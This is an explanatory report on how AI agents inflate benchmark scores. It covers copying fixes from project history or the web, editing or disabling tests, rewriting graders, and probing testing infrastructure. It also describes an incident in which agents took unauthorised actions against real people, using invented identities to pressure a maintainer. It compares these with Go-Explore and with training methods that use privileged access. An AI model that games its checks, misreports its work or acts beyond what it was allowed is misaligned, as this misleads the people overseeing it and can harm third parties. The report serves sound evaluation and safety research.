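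When a benchmark is built from old bugs, its container can hold the old version of the code while the project's change history still includes the later fix. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 tasks, discovered agents finding fixes in this history, according to *Background*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history.

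Searching a project's version history is often good practice. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that learned from the bug description that the fault was a regression, meaning something that used to work had broken. The agent searched the history for the original fix and found it. The paper argues that a developer would have done the same, so the leak comes from the benchmark's design. CAISI takes a similar view, defining cheating by the evaluator's intent. The score is misleading whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, though that understanding matters for other reasons.

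Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services measured how much the history adds to scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. They ran each model five times in the public containers and compared the results with those from copies with the same working files but no later history. No model had internet access.

Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, tested the combined effect of history and the internet. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a stricter harness that removes the history while the agent works and blocks the internet except for downloading software packages. The table shows some results from both studies on SWE-bench Pro.

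| Model | What the researchers closed off | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Later history | 54.6% | 53.7% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later history | 57.5% | 50.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Later history | 59.9% | 56.6% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | Later history | 57.8% | 43.4% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | History and most internet access | 87.1% | 73.0% | Jain |
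| Composer 2.5 | History and most internet access | 74.7% | 54.0% | Jain |

Access to the later history changed the order of the models. Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher than Opus 4.5 in the public containers, but about 3 points lower without that history. Of the 13 proprietary models that Gupta and colleagues tested, three lost more than 3 points and the other ten changed by about a point or less. The paper's summary gives 6.9 points as the largest effect, but its results for Alibaba's open models include a 14.4-point drop for Qwen3-Coder Next.

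A prompt can also greatly increase the effect of a rarely used leak. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before editing any file, its score in the public containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the later history, it scored 49.7%.

Jain's study also used another model to review the records of 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max. That model classified Opus as having found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the bundled history in 9%. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

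The successes in which Opus retrieved the fix were 63% of the total, or about 55% of all tasks at a success rate of 87.1%. Closing off the history and most of the internet lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without the retrieved fix. Even the 14 points may overstate what it gained from retrieved answers, because the stricter harness also blocks legitimate uses of the internet.

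When agents can reach the answers, a benchmark can exaggerate progress between models as well as individual scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Jain reports that Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the stricter one, with both models at their maximum effort setting. Cursor has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study.

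The two studies disagree about Opus 4.6. It lost 6.9 points on SWE-bench Pro when Gupta and colleagues removed only the history, but less than one point when Jain also blocked internet access. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts, and that telling models to keep working led to more attempts to find the answer. Readers therefore cannot correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount for leakage.

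Other teams have found the same kind of leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software for building SWE-bench Multilingual's containers had removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After the researchers removed the rest, none of the eight models they tested scored higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports second-hand that GLM-5.2's scores differed by 21.48 points between a baseline and a version with controls against such shortcuts.

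CAISI's own figures are much lower. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched the centre's past test records and found that models had succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of records for SWE-bench Verified, and by finding answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of records for Cybench, a set of security challenges. These are lower bounds from older models, and they count only successes that resulted from cheating, whereas Jain's 57% includes every run in which the model looked up the fix.

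### Changing the task

An agent can also change the state of its task without touching the answer or the scoring code. In Palisade Research's 2025 chess study, language models playing against a chess program altered the stored game instead of winning by legal moves. The grader could then record a win that no sequence of moves had produced.

It can be hard to say which actions count as doing the task. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents are told to attack a test server through a specified security flaw. Some agents instead crashed the server with a generic attack unrelated to the flaw, and the grader accepted the result. Hamin and Edelman found this in at least 4.8% of the records, by far the highest rate in their study.

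The instructions were partly responsible, because CAISI had not told the models that they had to use the specified flaw. It has since added a rule that counts any other method as a failure. It also relaxed a ban on looking up any additional information, because human researchers would normally inspect the target's source code. Some of the 4.8% may therefore have come from models that found a valid solution to the task as written.

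### Changing the tests or the scoring

METR also recorded o3 replacing the function that judged its answers with one that always reported success, on a set of programming-contest problems. Its submission contained only a trivial program. In CAISI's records for SWE-bench Verified, models disabled checks in at least 0.2% of cases in order to pass the tests.

Such behaviour is difficult to count on ordinary benchmarks, because a pass can come from an honest solution or a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules out honest passes by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. If the instructions call for a function that returns 2, for example, a changed test might require 3. An agent that follows the instructions will fail, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

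Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it, so no consistent program can pass both. A language model wrote the changes, and the researchers discarded any SWE-bench task that the original fix or an empty patch could still pass. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks. The other 103 tasks are short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

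The agents could read and edit the tests. Their prompt told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

These figures also include cheating that doesn't interfere with grading state. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code to satisfy one particular test. An agent that writes such code has read and exploited the grading state without changing the tests.

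ImpossibleBench gives agents unusually broad access by showing them the tests, which the original SWE-bench does not do. Its tasks also cannot be solved honestly, which may encourage behaviour that is rare elsewhere. It is therefore better for comparing models and protections against cheating than for estimating how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its security tests, in which agents must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that all the models it examined sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed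 the testing software or attacked systems outside the task.

AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which can't be compared directly with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

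### Acting outside the test environment

Grading state can also be on other machines. A configuration error made one of AISI's security tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

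Agents went further in July 2026, during a test in which they had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents were trying to solve their assigned security challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

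AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, since the test deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic reports that in a separate test, a different model, Claude Mythos 5.1, exploited a weakness in a partner's sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments.

### Protections and their measured effects

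The most direct protection is to keep the answer out of the agent's reach. For *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs agents without network access and deletes all history after the original bug report. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, hides the history until grading begins and blocks access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete and the official containers may still be vulnerable. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their containers, but Jain used copies made before the change.

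Closing only one route may achieve little, because an agent that can't find the fix in the history may still find it on the web. Some answers also remain after the history has been thoroughly cleaned. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) deleted the fix and everything after it, and checked before each run that nothing later remained. Its review of 386 runs still found five in which the agent had looked at an older change to a file that the reference fix also altered. Those older changes could not be removed without altering the task.

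Blocking the internet interferes with tasks that legitimately require it. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it now runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in security tests download packages and visit approved sites. CAISI does not report how much these changes reduced cheating.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to accept a wide range of results, which weakens the claim that every pass must be cheating. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents could no longer check their work against the tests.

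Read-only tests were a compromise in which agents could run the tests and learn from the results, but the grader undid any edits before scoring. This restored performance on the solvable tasks and worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests. It did not stop agents from writing code to fit the tests they could see. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests that check different values, which could catch some of this.

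Letting agents report a faulty task and end the attempt also reduced cheating in some models. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but changed much less for Opus 4.1. Scores on the solvable tasks fell only slightly.

Instructions alone have had mixed results. On one RE-Bench task, METR tried telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to exploit the scoring. With each instruction, o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of 20 attempts. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. That prompt told the model to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. Having this alternative to cheating may explain part of the difference, though the tasks were also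 very different.

Grading in a separate environment after the agent stops prevents the agent from interfering while the grader runs. None of these studies measured the effect of this separation alone, and BenchJack's results show that it isn't sufficient. SWE-bench already tests patches in a separate container, but BenchJack still achieved a near-perfect score because a patch could alter the reported test results. The container technology used in the Retro Contest and Pommerman has the same limitation if the grader accepts the container's output without checking it.

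Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. After one round of fixes, BenchJack's original methods almost entirely stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new methods, and the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The benchmarks that were harder to exploit strongly separated the agent from the grader and accepted results only in a fixed format.

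On AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, three rounds of repair reduced the exploitable share to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers had selected these four because their designs were sounder, so the result doesn't show that repeated repairs would work on other benchmarks. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a more capable auditor might find some.

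Reviewing each run's records can catch cheating that the barriers miss, but it is unreliable when the work is complex. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as reviewers detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is also unreliable, since AISI found that models did not consistently admit to it.

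None of these protections can remove an answer that a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives exposure to answers in training as a reason for abandoning that benchmark in February 2026. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flawed tasks too.

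## Where the comparison with game simulators holds and fails

A coding agent that finds the fix in a project's history resembles, in some ways, a program that reloads an Atari game, and published work has made parts of this comparison. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) applied Go-Explore's search to coding agents and said that a snapshot of an agent's container "plays the same role that a saved game does in search". *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, warns against measuring progress by "side-channel access to the simulator's internals". The wider comparison between the 2018 dispute over Go-Explore and agents that defeat their graders is this report's own, as are the four questions that test it.

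### What corresponds to what

Restoring a saved game has two counterparts. One is feeding a model's partial text back into it, which restores the earlier state completely.

An agent working in a container is harder to save than a game. Its state includes files, installed packages and running programs, along with the conversation that records what the model has already done. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints that also include a web browser's memory. Each checkpoint can start several new runs. However, restoring one closes its network connections, and if a task involves outside services, two restored copies may behave differently. Atari researchers face a similar problem when a saved game omits the state of a random number generator.

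Reading a game's memory is less like reading tests or answers. The console's RAM shows where the player and enemies are, but not which buttons to press. A reference answer is more like a list of winning button presses.

Some leaks fall in between. *CausalGame* hid the name of each scenario, but agents found it and repeated it in 20% to 62% of their final reports, depending on the model. Knowing the name did not complete the game for them, but the affected models survived 9 to 28 percentage points more often in trials with the leak. Some agents also tried to reset the game through an administrator's route after a failed submission. Atari researchers openly use hidden information and reset the game, but these agents did not have permission to do either.

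Choosing a simulator's starting state is like giving a language model a partly solved problem. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained robots to reach a goal from nearby starting points and then from more distant ones. Salimans and Chen did something similar with Montezuma's Revenge a year later. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with worked solutions. The model first starts near the end of a solution, and its starting point then moves back, at line breaks where possible, until it is given only the problem.

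### Restarting a solution to find the step that mattered

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used restarts to improve how language models learn mathematics. In their training, a model writes a solution in several steps and earns 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. That single score doesn't show which steps helped. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which also trained Go-Explore's networks, normally deals with this by training a second network to predict the chance of success from each point. VinePPO replaces those predictions with trial runs:

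1. The model writes a complete solution, and the program divides it into steps.
2. For each point between steps, the program feeds the problem and the partial solution back to the model, which finishes the solution nine times.
3. The share of correct finishes is the estimated value of that point.
4. The program subtracts the value before a step from the value after it. The difference is the step's advantage.
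5. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely.

With K finishes from each point, the estimates are

V(sₜ) = (correct finishes from sₜ) / K

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where sₜ is the text up to step t and aₜ is the step itself. After the last step, the actual result takes the place of the estimate.

In one of the paper's examples, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the model has to find g(4). It should solve f(x) = 4, but it sets out to calculate f(4) instead. That step has an advantage of −0.6. The steps before and after it have an advantage of 0, so training discourages the mistake without penalising the correct arithmetic that follows.

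Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO scored higher than PPO on both sets with both models. On the harder set, VinePPO brought the larger model to PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two thirds of the time, although each update took up to twice as long. The researchers also found that, for most of training, PPO's second network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

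The two methods differ only in how they estimate values, so this experiment isolates the benefit of restarting much better than any of the Go-Explore comparisons. But it has an accounting problem like the one with Go-Explore's frame counts. Each method got 64 training solutions per problem, and that number leaves out VinePPO's extra completions. The time comparison includes them, so it is fairer.

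Nobody seems to regard these restarts as cheating. The finished model answers new problems from the beginning, in one attempt. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that restarts from the middle of an episode are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the standard software interface allows a reset only to the initial state.

### Showing the model part of the answer

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) give a model the opening of a human-written solution during training but not during the test. They chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, so ordinary training had almost no successes to learn from. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that led to at least one correct answer. They trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings.

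When tested without hints, the model trained with them solved 15.5% of these problems at the first attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.6% before any training. A more useful test is HMMT, a 2025 mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set. The model scored 37.8% there with the new method and 31.0% with ordinary training. Hints mattered far more when training also included 1,000 easy problems. The model then solved 14.0% of the hard problems if trained with hints and 2.2% if trained without them, because without hints it concentrated on problems it could already solve.

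After being trained to copy the full solutions, the model solved only 2.0% of the hard problems, and its score on another competition, AIME 2025, fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues blame a mismatch between how people write solutions and how the model reasons.

Qu and colleagues tried telling the model to continue from the hint without restating or reworking it. This raised its success with hints but lowered its success without them. They cite Go-Explore as related work, but note that their method doesn't restore a state. It relies on the model following an instruction to build on the hint.

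In another common method, a model learns from a frozen copy of itself that can see the answer. The robot system OmniReset trained its camera-based policy in a similar way. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared such teachers with teachers that saw no answer. One small model achieved much of its improvement with a teacher that saw no answer. For another model, showing the teacher complete worked solutions added two percentage points. A method that uses privileged information can therefore owe most of its success to something else.

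### Searching from saved states

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) keeps Go-Explore's archive but replaces its hand-written rules and random button presses with a language model. GPT-4 chooses which saved state to return to, what to do there and which new states to keep.

In a difficult text-based cooking game, this program succeeded in 92% of games. When the researchers replaced the model's choices with random ones and kept every state, it never succeeded. On a task that involved moving objects around a grid, choosing saved states at random cut its success rate from 84% to 48%. As with the Atari planners, being able to reload states was not enough without a good way to choose among them.

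Lu and colleagues gave the competing agents the same number of game steps, but those agents had no archive of states to restore. The critics who objected to Go-Explore's 2018 chart could make the same objection here. The paper does state its assumption that the simulator can restore states, and suggests that a model could instead follow a record of its earlier actions. It measures only whether the search finds a solution, and has no equivalent of Go-Explore's robustification phase.

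Graviet and Shah tested a similar search on five command-line tasks, with five runs per task and a budget of one million tokens per run. Restarting from scratch solved the task in 17 of 25 runs, while continuing from snapshots solved it in 6. The restored machines still contained earlier mistakes, and each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing.

Snapshots did better on a task the researchers built, where progress was stored in a database that the saved code changes did not include. Agents that started from a snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 runs, while those that started afresh never did. The experiments are small. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose snapshots they used, which makes the unfavourable main result more credible.

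*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored both the files and the conversation, and got much better results. When an attempt fails, the model reads the grader's feedback, such as which tests failed, then picks a point to return to and writes the first new step. The table shows how this affected GPT-5.6 Luna's results on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
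| One attempt | 42.5% |
| At least one success in four fresh attempts | 68.1% |
| Saved states with detailed feedback and a new first step | 85.8% |
| Saved states with only pass or fail as feedback | 53.1% |
| Saved states without the new first step | 49.6% |

With restored states but without either kind of help, the model solved fewer tasks than it did in four fresh attempts, though it also used far fewer tokens. Most of the improvement therefore depended on what the model learned from the grader. Liu and colleagues say these results do not measure unassisted performance.

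They then used the same technique to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and removed the grader's analysis from its training text. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, apparently with a single attempt per task. Ordinary training on the same tasks lowered it to 39.3%. As with Go-Explore, privileged access helped produce a skill that worked without that access.

An agent can also get the benefits of a simulator without privileged access by writing the simulator itself. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, every action counts towards the score. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had agents write a program that imitated each game and check it against what they had observed. They could then try out moves in the program without affecting their score. This is closer to a Go player thinking ahead than to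 reloading an emulator, because the program contains only what the agent has worked out.

### Counting the best of many attempts

Some published scores count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time.

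This is a limited form of restoration, in which the program can return only to the beginning, as every benchmark allows between tests. The extra points come from using the grader afterwards to find the successful attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can do the same in practice, but someone with 16 different answers to an unfamiliar mathematics question may have no way to tell which is right.

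A benchmark's average score for one attempt also can't be converted into its average for several attempts, or vice versa. After training with hints, Qu and colleagues' model solved 15.5% of the hard problems in one attempt and 42.5% in 16. If all the problems had been equally difficult for it, it would have solved about 93% in 16 attempts, so repeated attempts must have helped a great deal on some problems and very little on others.

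### Four questions about access

These cases differ in whether the researcher or the agent obtained the access, whether it was disclosed in the published result, whether it was used to read or change whatever decides the score, and whether anyone tested the result again without it.

| Case | Who took the access | Disclosed | Effect on what decides the score | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
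| Go-Explore on Atari | Researchers | Yes | Reloads the game's score, but only to a value the route had earned | Yes, the finished policy plays from the start |
| A model that edits its tests | Agent | Usually only if reviewers notice | Changes it | Only if the grader puts the original tests back |
| A harness that reads game memory | Researchers | Yes, if they describe the harness | Reads the state of the game and changes nothing | Only if the same model also plays from the screen |
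| The best of many attempts | Researchers | Yes, if they label the score | Uses the grader's verdicts to choose an attempt | Yes, if they also report single attempts |

The first question doesn't always have a clear answer. *Planarian* (2026) describes a game harness that reads the game's live state, removes anything a player couldn't observe and lets the model roll back to an earlier state after a bad move. The model decides when to use the save function, but the researchers provide it, so the access is still authorised. *CheatBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an agent that comes across an opportunity to cheat and one that takes it.

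Intent can be hard to establish from an agent's records. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit only when the agent's commands make their purpose clear, for example when they edit the program that collects the results. It lists ambiguous cases separately. Its reviewers don't require the model to have stated its purpose, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning is visible.

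An agent that copies an answer it was able to read still gives a correct answer, but if it edits a test, passing may be no evidence that its work is correct. *BenchShield* (2026) classified the conditions that had made exploits possible and found that the most common was grading state the agent could write to, ahead of exposed answers.

The two problems also need different fixes. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on several kinds of task, keeps protected test files separate and restores them so that an agent's edits cannot affect the score. This is also state restoration, but here it protects the grader. Restoring the files does not stop models from copying answers, so *Maco-RL* also removes the project history and the spare copies of finished code that its models had been using.

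### One problem or two

Both cases can be seen as failures to specify the allowed interface. In 2018, the Atari benchmark's recommendations had no clear rule about whether a learning agent could restore saved states, and the Go-Explore team and its critics made different assumptions. *CausalGame* was meant to hide the scenario's name, but left it in a field that agents could request. In both cases, an agent could do something that readers of the score might have assumed was impossible, so the score needs reinterpreting whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

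On this view, the remedy is to define the access and enforce it. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does this for coding agents that control simulated robots. In the standard setting, the agent receives only sensor data and normally cannot reset the scene. In the privileged setting, it can read the simulator's full state and reset as often as it likes. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks with privileged access and 30% of the same tasks without it. Resets helped it more than knowing the exact state of the objects did.

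The agent has privileged access to the simulator and can use it without limit, but it cannot grade itself. It submits a list of robot movements or, for some tasks, a control program, and a separate container runs the submission to test whether it works. Wang and colleagues also removed the expert demonstrations that came with the original tasks, so agents couldn't copy a known solution.

That choice also supports the opposing view, that openly using a simulator feature has little in common with an agent defeating its grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for exploits that target the mechanism that measures success. This is a narrower category than satisfying the wording of an objective while missing its purpose. Go-Explore's reloads did not target that mechanism. Critics could object to the reloads because the team had described them, whereas someone who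 sees a score from edited tests may not know that anything is wrong.

An agent's unauthorised access is also evidence about how it might behave elsewhere. An agent that edits tests after being told not to may ignore other instructions too. Reloading an emulator was the researchers' decision, so it is not comparable evidence about the network they trained.

The interface view better explains what a score means, but it doesn't fully explain what went wrong when an agent knowingly breaks a rule. Cases where the rule itself is unclear are harder. Go-Explore's search exploited the treasure-room bug using only the joystick, and had no instruction to avoid it. A coding agent that looks through a project's history may be doing what a competent developer would do. Neither shows disregard for instructions, but both can produce a score that overstates the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.
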